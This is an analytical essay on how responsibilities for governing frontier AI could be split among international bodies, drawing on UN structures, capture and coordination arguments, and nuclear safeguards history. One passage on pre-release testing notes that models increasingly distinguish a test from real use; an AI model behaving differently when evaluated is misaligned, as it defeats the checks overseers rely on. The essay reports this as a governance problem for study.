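# How responsibilities for frontier AI could be divided among international bodies

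## The tasks to be divided and the kinds of international body

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write text and software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. A small number of companies in a few countries build them, but their uses and risks cross borders. International governance of frontier AI means governments and others working together to assess the risks, agree on rules, check that companies and states follow them, and spread the benefits. No single body does all of this now. Proposals differ on whether one body should do it all or several should split the work, and on which parts belong inside the United Nations.

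Many of the proposals borrow from existing organisations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, traces the models to civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and finance, with nuclear bodies prominent in proposals on safety standards, monitoring or verification. The choice of precedent depends heavily on the task an author has in mind, so authors who seem to disagree about the right precedent may only be thinking of different tasks.

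### How companies make a frontier model, and where an outsider could step in

A developer starts by collecting and filtering very large amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, software uses this data to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model captures general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and developers alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They also add filters, a user interface and tools such as web access. The company then deploys the system, making it available to its own staff or to customers, and keeps updating it. In practice, these stages overlap. This outline follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment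 by more than 100 independent experts.

An outside body could step in at six points: at the chips and data centres, before training, during training, before internal use, before release, and after an incident.

Chips and data centres are physical and expensive, so an international body could register them, restrict their sale or attach monitoring devices before anyone has a particular model in mind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, examines what inspectors could check when a developer uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers describe their declared computing accurately and that nobody is running a large undeclared cluster elsewhere. The paper describes six layers of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between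 chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The methods that rely on people could start soonest. The hardware methods will probably be possible to evade until engineers solve many open problems.

A model cannot be tested before it is trained, so a body that approves training runs in advance has to rely on the amount of computation planned, the developer's precautions and forecasts of what the model will do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility that national regimes will need to preapprove frontier training runs, audit data centres and require independent evaluations throughout training. Evaluations during training can test the partly trained model while the developer can still stop. They would have to continue into post-training, because recent gains have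 come increasingly from that stage and from extra computation at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. For the same reason, a rule that counts only pre-training operations misses part of what makes a model capable.

Internal use is the easiest point to overlook. A company can use a finished model for its own research without selling it to anyone, and outsiders know very little about how companies do this.

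Before release, a body can test the complete product. Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers to measure how far a model increases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before deploying it widely. However, such tests predict real-world behaviour poorly, and models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The decision to release a model matters more when it is open-weight, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them. If a model runs on a company's own servers, a body could order the company to repair or suspend it after an incident.

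AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own, blur the boundaries between development, testing and deployment, according to a companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The report also warns that tests before deployment are a weak guide to how agents behave in use. If so, agents need further checks after they are approved for release.

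### The functions

A function is one task of governance, and an allocation specifies which body performs which function. Eight functions cover most of what the proposals contain.

| Function | What the body does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Sums up the evidence on capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
| Standard-setting | Writes rules for states or developers to meet | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) |
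| Licensing | Permits or refuses a particular activity | International Seabed Authority, for mineral exploration beyond national jurisdiction |
| Inspection | Checks sites, records or instruments | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Judging breaches | Decides whether the facts amount to a violation | Dispute settlement at the World Trade Organization (WTO) |
| Enforcement | Imposes a cost or stops the activity | UN Security Council |
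| Joint research | Pools scientists and equipment | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |
| Sharing of access | Helps countries to obtain and use the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) also lists eight functions, but it groups audits, evaluations, certificates and licences under "monitor compliance" and lists the control of inputs such as chips separately. Separating inspection, licensing and judgement helps in deciding who should do what, because the people who establish a fact need not be the people who decide how to respond to it. Baker and colleagues raise a related worry about monitoring devices that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. By contrast, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes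 a single agency that would write standards, carry out inspections and promote access.

### Degrees of being inside the United Nations

Putting AI "under the UN" could mean at least four arrangements, which differ greatly in how much control the UN would have over the resulting body.

The Security Council has by far the strongest powers. Under the United Nations Charter, all members agree to carry out its decisions, and once it has found a threat to the peace, it can order an interruption of trade or communications, or resort to force. A substantive decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but no such rule applies to sanctions, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The United States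 and China, which are home to leading frontier AI developers, both have this power.

The General Assembly includes every UN member and has no veto, but it can mostly only make recommendations to states. It has firmer powers within the UN, where it approves the budget, divides the cost among members and creates subsidiary bodies, as it did with the scientific panel and dialogue on AI. The Security Council's permanent members also keep some influence over the UN's staff, because the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Council's recommendation (Congressional Research Service, 2025). According to the UN, its funds and programmes, such as the environment programme, rely on voluntary contributions, which presumably gives large donors influence beyond their formal votes.

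Specialised agencies are autonomous organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets. Under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, the UN's Economic and Social Council makes agreements with them and can then coordinate their work through consultation and recommendations, but it cannot give them orders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a typical specialised agency. Its 193 member states meet in an assembly every three years, agree a budget and elect a smaller council. According to ICAO, the council appoints the head of the staff, adopts aviation standards and may arbitrate between members. ICAO's *Elections of the Council* sets out rules that give some seats to states of "chief importance" in air transport, some to large providers of navigation facilities and some to regions that would otherwise go unrepresented. A similar scheme could give leading AI states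 a near-guaranteed place without giving them a veto.

Changing such a treaty is slow. In October 2016, states signed an amendment to enlarge ICAO's council from 36 seats to 40. It took effect nearly ten years later, on 12 June 2026, when Ecuador deposited the 128th ratification (ICAO, 2026). An AI agency with a mandate fixed in treaty text could face the same procedure whenever changes in the technology made the wording outdated.

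Related organisations, such as the IAEA, the chemical weapons inspectorate (OPCW) and the WTO, have agreements with the UN that resemble those of specialised agencies but do not refer to Articles 57 and 63, according to UNGM's *The UN System Organizations*, a page of the UN's procurement portal. The United Nations system chart of March 2025 describes both groups as separate and independent from the UN, so the legal difference between them is fairly small. Reporting lines probably matter more. In the chart's 2015 edition (United Nations, 2015), the IAEA and the OPCW report to the Security Council and the General Assembly, while the WTO has no duty to report to the Assembly. Reporting to the Security Council gives inspectors a route to binding sanctions but also subjects their work to the veto.

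### Bodies outside it

The literature review *International AI Institutions*, by Maas and Villalobos (2023), distinguishes formal intergovernmental organisations, treaty secretariats with narrow mandates, and informal clubs of states such as the G7, whose members choose whom to admit. Other kinds of body are industry bodies and networks of national agencies, such as the one that links national AI safety institutes. The categories overlap a little. For example, the OPCW carries out a treaty and is also a related organisation of the UN.

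| Kind of body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who votes | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | The Assembly elects ten members; five are permanent | UN members | Fifteen states | Each permanent member, except on procedure |
| General Assembly and its subsidiary bodies | The Assembly sets the method for each body | UN members, plus donors | All members, one vote each | Nobody |
| Specialised agency (ICAO) | The elected council appoints the head | Member states | All states in the assembly; elected states in the council | Nobody |
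| Related organisation (IAEA) | The board appoints the head, with the member states' approval | Member states | All states in the conference; a smaller group on the board | Nobody, until a case reaches the Security Council |
| Treaty body (Biological Weapons Convention support unit) | The parties or a host organisation | The parties | The parties | Every party, where the rule is consensus |
| Club (G7) | Each government sends its own people | Each member, with the host bearing most | Members, usually by consensus | Every member |
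| Network of national agencies | Each government, for its own agency | Each government | Agencies, usually by consensus | Each agency can decline to take part |
| Industry body (ML Commons) | Members, through a board | Members | Members | No state; a large company can threaten to leave |

### State control, capture and coordination

State control is the power of governments, alone or together, to direct or block what an international body does. Some of it is unavoidable, and much of it is desirable because many governments answer to voters, while international officials do not. The table shows only formal control. Evidence of control in practice would be cases where a government blocked, delayed or changed a decision, withheld a contribution, or turned away an inspector.

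A body is captured when it serves a company, an industry or one government instead of its founding purpose. Capture is hard to prove. One lenient ruling is weak evidence, because it may be correct. A convincing case needs both a channel of influence, such as a company paying the body, drafting its rules or supplying its staff, and a series of decisions that independent experts cannot reconcile with the body's mandate. Money is the obvious channel. *International AI Institutions* summarises a proposal by Chowdhury for AI companies to fund a global body through unrestricted and unconditional contributions. Those terms weaken the link between payment and influence, but a body that gets all its income from the companies it judges would still have reasons to keep them happy.

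Coordination is the degree to which bodies avoid gaps, duplicated work and contradictory rules. Evidence about it is easier to collect. Signs of poor coordination include a model that no body tested before internal use, two teams inspecting one data centre for the same purpose, and a release that one body permits and another forbids. Another sign is forum shopping, which means taking a matter to the body most likely to give the answer one wants.

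### A test case

Suppose a company based in state A wants to train a model with 10^27 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training) in a data centre in state B, and to sell access to it in state C. With 100,000 chips that each achieve 10^15 useful operations a second, the run takes 10^27 / (10^5 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Baker and colleagues had runs of this scale in mind for inspection, and somebody could intervene at any point during those four months.

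The three states have different powers over the company. A can regulate the company and its managers. B controls the site, the electricity and inspectors' entry, but loses much of its power when training ends, because the company can copy the weights to servers elsewhere. C can do little more than close its market. Without an international arrangement, A might approve a training run that B knows little about, and C might not hear of the model until sales begin.

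Every allocation has to specify who approves this training run, who carries out inspections, and who approves release, including use inside the company before any sale. It also has to specify who can stop the training or the release, and who hears appeals.

Appeals are easy to overlook, and existing UN bodies could do little for the company. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, so A would have to take up the company's complaint. If the losing state ignored the judgment, the United Nations Charter would let the winner turn to the Security Council, where a permanent member could veto enforcement. A council like ICAO's could arbitrate between A and B, but it might be ruling on standards it had adopted itself. Gutierrez, whose plan also appears in *International AI Institutions*, proposes an arbitration board that would hear complaints from AI developers as well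 as states.

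## One body or several: the arguments about control, capture and coordination

One international organisation could approve test runs, inspect data centres, rule on releases and hear companies' appeals. Governments could also divide those jobs among four organisations, or leave some of them to clubs and national agencies. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the two approaches by looking at how governments had handled trade, the environment, health and other issues. They call governance centralised when a single umbrella body has authority over an issue, and fragmented when there is a patchwork of organisations that differ in scope, membership and often rules. Most issues fall somewhere in between. Trade is close to the centralised end because of the WTO, while the environment is much more fragmented.

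Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue that a central body would have more political power than several separate ones and that countries could take part at lower cost. They also argue that it would be slow to act and would have to trade wide membership against strict rules. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement, depending on the design. They chose historical cases to illustrate each point, so their evidence is better at showing what can go wrong than how often it does.

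### Political power and the cost of taking part

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The protocol encouraged industry to replace them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Governments were therefore promoting under one treaty what they wanted to reduce under others. Nobody had the authority to settle the conflict, because the parties to environmental treaties have no duty to defer to the UN Environment Programme when their mandates overlap. According to Cihon and colleagues, it ended only with the protocol's Kigali Amendment, which takes a long time to implement.

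Something similar could easily happen with AI. A development agency might pay for poorer countries to adopt open-weight models while a safety body was trying to prevent the release of the same models. However, the parties to the Montreal Protocol did eventually fix the HFC problem without a central environmental body. The case suggests that separate regimes can correct their contradictions, but slowly.

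The WTO is the main example on the other side. Its members apply common rules, such as the duty to treat all other members equally, across most of world trade. Its influence extends well beyond trade, because negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules. Cihon and colleagues call this a chilling effect and count it as evidence of how powerful a central body can become. But the effect also meant that negotiators gave up a useful tool because of an organisation with a different purpose. A powerful AI body whose main mandate was to spread the technology could have the same effect on safety rules elsewhere, which is one reason to be wary of combining promotion and regulation.

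Governments should also need less time and money to deal with a central body. They have signed hundreds of environmental agreements, creating what lawyers call "treaty congestion". Delegations travel to separate meetings, file separate reports and pay for separate secretariats that partly duplicate one another. The burden is greatest for poorer states and civil society groups. In AI, each additional body would also have to hire machine learning specialists, who are scarce and expensive. But a single body would need fewer staff only if its functions required the same people, and a laboratory that tests models would share few staff with a tribunal that hears appeals.

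### Slow to create and hard to change

Cihon and colleagues use trade and climate negotiations to show that ambitious regimes with many members take a long time to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree an average tariff cut of 26% under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree a cut of 38%. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force.

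The tariff comparison is rough. The number of parties grew more than sixfold between the two rounds, which may explain more of the delay than centralisation does. The Uruguay Round also ended with the creation of the WTO, whose power is the best argument for a central body. Still, the delay would matter a great deal for AI, because a company could complete the 116-day test run almost 24 times in a row in 91 months.

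Such negotiations are harder when a few states have much larger stakes than the others and when expertise is very uneven. Both are true of AI, where expertise is uneven among states and between states and companies. Small groups of like-minded governments can often move faster, and crises can also speed up negotiations. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a later book by Maas, argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, citing the League of Nations and the United Nations. If he is right, governments may create an AI body quickly after a disaster, using whatever design is already available.

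A central body may struggle to adapt. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its participation and rule-making in the 1990s. Cihon and colleagues also worry that the public failure of a flagship AI institution would discredit later proposals, and that an ineffective body that survived would block better ones. They suggest periodic renegotiation, sunset clauses and a modular structure that lets members add or replace parts without reopening the whole treaty.

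By contrast, they argue, a decentralised system fails completely only if all its parts break or stop innovating at the same time. This seems too optimistic where each body has a different job. If the only inspectorate stops working, a working standards body and scientific panel cannot find an undeclared data centre. Several bodies protect against failure only if they can do one another's work, which means paying for some of the duplication that a central body is supposed to remove.

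### Wide membership or strict rules

Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change expected opposition in the United States Senate, so they chose a system of pledges and reviews with few legal obligations, which the president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew, but the weaker terms applied to every member. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a central AI body would probably have to limit its membership to keep its rules strict, or accept lenient rules to attract many members.

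Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the talks moved to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Separate agreements can avoid such objections, because a state that rejects the full package may accept one part of it. Some scholars think the Asia-Pacific Partnership, a US-led climate initiative, helped in this way by securing non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

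How much a narrow membership weakens an agreement depends on how many states matter, which is dozens for climate change but currently far fewer for frontier AI. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a UN University working paper without peer review, concede that an agreement among a handful of states could cover the vast majority of advanced AI operations. Chesterman thinks a regime has to be global to be effective, since companies can look for more permissive jurisdictions. Both could be right at different times. A small group may be enough while frontier training needs rare chips and enormous data centres, but it would cover less as the same capabilities became cheaper to reproduce elsewhere.

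### Choosing a forum

Developing countries wanted the UN's trade and development conference, UNCTAD, to deal with intellectual property, but rich countries pushed the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of poorer members. The United States has backed most successful moves of this kind, according to Cihon and colleagues. Having many forums therefore tends to help those who are already powerful.

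Campaigners can use the same tactic. Frustrated with slow talks on landmines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, activists and sympathetic governments took the issue elsewhere and produced the Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. However, several powerful states have resisted international rules on mines. A similar treaty on frontier AI training could state a strong principle but leave out the countries where the training happens.

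Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms had representatives on the OECD's expert group but did not appear to give the same priority to UN meetings such as the Internet Governance Forum. In the test case, the company's most valuable choice is probably where to put its data centre. If state B imposes a demanding inspection and another state with enough electricity does not, the company can choose the other state before any international body has heard of the run.

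### Whether separate bodies coordinate

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one issue, with none in charge of the others. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004, in work on plant genetic resources, and it has become the standard description of AI governance, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). Cihon and colleagues add that a complex has at least three regimes, whose interactions may cause problems.

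Klein and Patrick make the most direct case for accepting several bodies instead of one in the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their model is climate governance, which involves a UN convention, the Montreal Protocol, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and networks of cities. They see three advantages for AI. First, governments can make progress on several problems at once, with a different body for each. Second, they can vary the membership, so that a narrow coalition handles what a universal body could not agree on, and companies have formal seats where their participation is necessary. Third, they can begin with declarations and voluntary norms instead of waiting for a treaty.

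Klein and Patrick acknowledge that dividing responsibilities among several bodies has drawbacks. With no one directing the whole, there will be gaps and redundant initiatives, and it becomes harder to hold governments to account. Dissatisfied states also find it easier to shop for a forum or to found a rival one. Political scientists call founding a rival forum "competitive regime creation". Klein and Patrick cite cyberspace as a warning because disagreement among the major powers has left its governance extremely fragmented.

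Supporters of decentralisation often rely on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage water and fisheries through many overlapping institutions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) applies her idea of "polycentric" governance to AI, on the grounds that networks suit a complex and fast-changing field better than a single point of control. The comparison is loose because a company cannot see what a competitor is training in a guarded data centre the way fishers can often see one another's boats.

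Separate bodies sometimes organise themselves. Several organisations have tried to reduce greenhouse gas emissions within their own remits, often at the request of the parties to the UN climate convention. The GATT and many smaller trade treaties eventually came together in the WTO, but only after decades with a good deal of forum shopping and inaction. For AI, a 2025 study summarised in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* coded more than a hundred institutions and found them concentrated in Europe, with no hierarchy and little specialisation by function. If that is right, the division of labour that Klein and Patrick hope for had not yet emerged by itself.

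In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, a paper from the Technology Policy Institute in Washington, Wallsten (2026) calls the regime complex "incomplete, not wrong". He thinks separate bodies could coordinate if they had common concepts and common evidence about which rules work. He notes that "AI safety" alone has at least four meanings, from technical research on a model's goals to the design of institutions. Shared definitions would help two inspectorates compare results, but they would do much less for governments that understand each other and want different things.

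*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes this objection. It accepts that regime complex theory describes commercial AI, where standards organisations, the EU's AI Act and company ethics boards overlap. But it argues that strategic AI is divided between opposed security blocs that are not trying to solve a shared problem. NATO faces Chinese military programmes, and American chip controls face a Chinese campaign for self-sufficiency. The distinction is useful, but the same frontier model can have both commercial and strategic uses. Chesterman recalls the dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic over military uses of Claude, a general-purpose model that ordinary businesses also buy. An international body that covered only commercial AI would have to decide how to treat such a model.

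Cihon and colleagues expected fragmentation to persist for some time and recommended monitoring it rather than creating a central body. They proposed watching for conflicts between different bodies' rules, deliberate coordination, and signs that the bodies were filling gaps without being told to. The evidence could come from surveys of officials and comparisons of the bodies' documents. They suggested that the OECD or the UN's board of agency heads review the results regularly, and that governments then decide whether to centralise further.

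### Capture: one target or many meetings

With a single body, lobbyists have only one organisation to influence, which lowers their costs, and success is worth more because that body decides everything. Cihon and colleagues cite corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. They state the influence as fact in their main text but describe it as an accusation in their summary. One disputed episode cannot show that centralisation made the organisation easier to capture, but it does make it hard to assume that a large UN agency is immune to capture.

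However, a company with a large policy department can send people to every meeting of every body, while a small charity cannot. A fragmented system therefore contributes to capture, because the groups most likely to contradict the companies are absent. The companies' technical expertise makes this worse. Hausenloy and Dennis note that during the Montreal Protocol negotiations, DuPont and other chemical companies supplied valuable information about the cost and feasibility of substitutes, but also lobbied for longer phase-out periods. Regulators of frontier AI would depend on companies in much the same way, whether they worked for one body or several.

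Delay may also make capture more likely. Wallsten describes a model by Callander in which policymakers race to learn enough about a new industry before it has enough political power to shape its own regulation. On this account, a central body that takes ten years to negotiate could be under industry influence from the start.

Whether several bodies resist capture better than one depends largely on how their decisions combine. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a company wants approval for a dangerous training run, which a captured body would approve and an honest one would refuse. Each body has a 0.2 probability of being captured, independently of the others. A single body would therefore approve the run with a probability of 0.2. If three bodies must all approve, the probability falls to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If approval from any one of the three is enough, it rises to 1 − 0.8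 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488, because the company fails only when all three are honest.

The same arithmetic applies to safe runs. Suppose each body has a 0.2 probability of wrongly refusing a safe run, perhaps through error or because a rival company has influenced it. If all three must approve, the probability that at least one blocks the run is 0.488. Requiring all three approvals therefore reduces the chance that a dangerous run goes ahead, but more than doubles the chance that a safe one is refused, compared with requiring only one body's approval.

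| Who must approve | Dangerous run passes (independent bodies) | Safe run blocked (independent bodies) | Dangerous run passes (one power captures all the bodies or none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All of three | 0.008 | 0.488 | 0.2 |
| Any two of three | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.2 |
| Any one of three | 0.488 | 0.008 | 0.2 |

Requiring two approvals out of three roughly halves both errors compared with a single body, so it may be a sensible default. Requiring all three makes more sense where a wrong approval is irreversible, as with the release of open weights, and a delay would do little harm. However, each extra approval takes time and money, which large companies can spare more easily. Wallsten cites research by Lancieri and colleagues on how heavy regulation can favour established firms in this way.

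The last column is the most important one for frontier AI. If one power dominates all three bodies, they act as one and the protection disappears. Even a modest chance of this raises the risk considerably. If there is a 0.1 probability that one power controls all three, and capture is otherwise independent, a dangerous run passes the full chain with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107, about 13 times the 0.008 for independent bodies.

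Independence is also hard to achieve when so few actors matter. Chesterman complains that Maas's book discusses capture only briefly, although a few firms in a few countries control computing power, cloud services, model development and deployment. In the test case, state A might be the company's home government, the largest donor to all three bodies and the source of most of their technical staff. The bodies could then give the same answer even if they had separate treaties. They could also make the same honest mistake if they all relied on the company's own safety tests.

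### Who pays

Funding is one of the easiest ways for a single power to influence several bodies at once. Wallsten reviewed existing institutions that work on AI or could serve as models for such work, and concluded that relying on one funder creates a single point of failure, even when the funder means well. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely paid for, has produced useful work such as a database of incidents, but he thinks its dependence on those companies pulls it towards consensus and away from findings that would embarrass them.

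Government funding has its own risks. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million, and within about eighteen months the government had renamed it and changed its mission. The British government also renamed its institute, which had £100 million and strong technical staff, and in Wallsten's view narrowed its scope. The British example is weaker evidence, since a government may have good reasons to change an agency's priorities. Both cases still show how quickly a national agency can change direction, which matters for any international system that relies on a network of such agencies.

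The Oversight Board that reviews content decisions at Meta is his best example of protected funding. Meta put $280 million into an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. The board mostly decides individual cases about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Secure funding lets it act freely within that mandate but does not give it authority over larger questions about the company.

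Wallsten proposes a research institute for AI with a $250 million endowment, which frontier companies could provide. Withdrawing 5% a year would yield $12.5 million, slightly more than the institute would need for fourteen resident scholars and a visiting programme. Donors would have no board seats, no veto and no right to reclaim their gifts. Trustees would serve staggered terms, and the institute would publish its conflict-of-interest rules.

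With such an endowment, donors could no longer threaten to withdraw their money, but they would still have some influence. Wallsten cites research showing that founders have the most influence when they create an institution, because they choose its first board and write its mandate. He claims that companies could not capture the institute once it existed, but this does not address what they could do before then.

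It would also be hard to fund an inspectorate this way. If inspections cost $100 million a year, the same withdrawal rate would require an endowment of $2 billion. Even a modest version is difficult. The founders of the Santa Fe Institute, Wallsten's main model for a small independent research centre, hoped for an endowment of $300 million, but forty years later the institute was running on $9 million to $11 million a year with recurring deficits. Governments may also reject inspectors who do not depend on them for money, since the budget is one of their few means of control. Compulsory contributions from many states, fixed by a formula for several years at a time, seem a more realistic compromise.

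### Which functions suit the United Nations

The best argument for the UN is that almost every country is already a member. In 2024, a UN advisory body estimated that only the seven G7 states had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states had joined none, according to Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher. In *Should the UN govern global AI?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2024) agree that the UN can bring together more countries than the OECD, the G7 or coalitions of AI leaders, and can help to widen access to AI.

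Hausenloy and Dennis point to the UN's record of establishing norms, such as those in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. They add that most UN members have no stake in the success of any particular AI company, so they may be freer to pressure the companies and their home governments. This is an advantage over a group of leading AI states, whose members would be judging their own industries.

The objections differ by function. For enforcement, the main problem is the veto, which would also limit any AI agency that referred violations to the Security Council, as the IAEA does. For rules that must change quickly, the main problem is the time it takes to reach consensus. Even ICAO, which has technical staff and no veto, takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, according to Hausenloy and Dennis.

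They also argue that the UN has too little technical expertise to assess frontier models. They cite a study in which science and technology made up only 2% of UN agendas between 1980 and 2015, against 83% for human rights, development, security and governance. But the topics diplomats discuss are a poor measure of what specialists in the agencies know. A new agency with its own budget could hire experts, although it would have to compete with companies and national institutes for them. Funding may be the harder problem. Chesterman writes that at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 there was no appetite for an ambitious new institution and even less money.

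The UN's members are states, while companies make most of the important decisions about frontier AI. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted at that summit, governments committed themselves to making their digital laws consistent with international law by 2030, but they only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Any organisation of states would have this problem, inside or outside the UN. National governments can overcome it by regulating their own companies, provided that the leading AI states are willing to do so.

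Hausenloy and Dennis therefore want the UN to concentrate on norms and consensus, and to leave technical regulation to others for now. For example, the UN would draft guidelines for sanctions, which member states would enforce through fines, liability and exclusion from their markets. In the longer term, they can imagine a binding framework with all 193 members and effective audits. Kerry and colleagues are more cautious, and say that the UN should not displace other efforts and that a single body should not be the goal for the foreseeable future.

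This division would leave the UN with scientific assessment, broad consultation and help for poorer countries, while smaller groups handled inspections and decisions about particular models. It would suit states A and B in the test case, which have a company and a data centre to bargain with, whereas state C has only customers. If the smaller groups did not admit C, it could raise its concerns at the UN, but the decision to train the model would already have been made elsewhere.

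## Nuclear safeguards: an agency, the Security Council and a suppliers' group

For half a century, governments have divided control of nuclear technology among several bodies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. IAEA inspectors check these countries' nuclear material, the agency's Board of Governors decides whether a country has broken its obligations, and the Security Council can impose sanctions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which is not part of the UN, coordinates export controls. The Carnegie Endowment recounts that three founders of OpenAI called for an "IAEA for superintelligence" in 2023, but the IAEA is only one part of this arrangement.

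### The single authority that failed

The United States first proposed giving almost all responsibility for nuclear control to one international body. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, argued that an international authority should run the dangerous nuclear plants itself, because inspectors could not reliably police plants in national hands. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the official version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the authority would control every activity dangerous to world security and have licensing powers.

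Baruch put much more weight on punishment. His list of offences, quoted in Evatt's message to Australian colleagues, *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, included possessing a bomb, seizing the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. The permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over such offences. Time's *Faces to the Sun* described warm approval in the room, but many delegates privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

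Within days, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko made a counter-proposal. Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised it in a telegram as a ban on making and using atomic weapons, with the destruction of existing stocks. The two governments disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and managers while the United States still had the only bombs, and without a veto it could expect to lose most votes. The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. The talks had stalled by 1948, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

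According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, AI researchers mostly treat this failure as a warning, although Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control. But Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have believed that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to UMD Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. If so, keeping the veto would probably not have saved the plan, and its failure is weak evidence that a central authority could not have worked. The dispute over who goes first seems more relevant to AI, because a leading country would have to accept limits before it knew whether its rivals would.

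### Who does what now

The IAEA began work in 1957 with two tasks, promoting nuclear energy and safeguarding it. The NPT later gave it most of its inspection work. Each country without nuclear weapons declares what nuclear material it has and where. To check whether any has gone missing, inspectors measure and sample the material, compare it with the plant's records, and install seals and cameras. National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether to license a reactor.

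The NPT exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, which are also the permanent members of the Security Council. They accept some inspections voluntarily.

The IAEA's statute sets out the steps that follow when inspectors find a problem, as Fisher (2023) describes in a paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The director general reports non-compliance to the Board. The Board calls on the country to correct the problem and reports the case to all IAEA members, the General Assembly and the Security Council. If the country still refuses, the Board can suspend or end the agency's assistance, which is a weak penalty for a country with its own enrichment plants. Stronger penalties have to come from the Security Council. VCDNP (2022) counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history.

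### Iran, from referral to restored sanctions

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. In 2002, an opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and in September 2005 the Board found the country in non-compliance. The Board voted to report the case to the Security Council in February 2006, with all five of the Council's permanent members in favour. The Council first demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and then, in December, imposed sanctions. It tightened them several times up to 2010, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

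In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in a deal with the major powers, and the Council lifted its sanctions. The negotiators knew that Russia or China could veto any attempt to reimpose them, so they created a mechanism that diplomats call "snapback". If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto a resolution to do so, and could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to protect Iran from them.

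The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped carrying out its side in 2021. Meanwhile, IAEA inspectors were trying to explain traces of uranium at sites Iran had not declared. Their inquiry began in 2018, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, the United States joined in, and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to the damaged sites.

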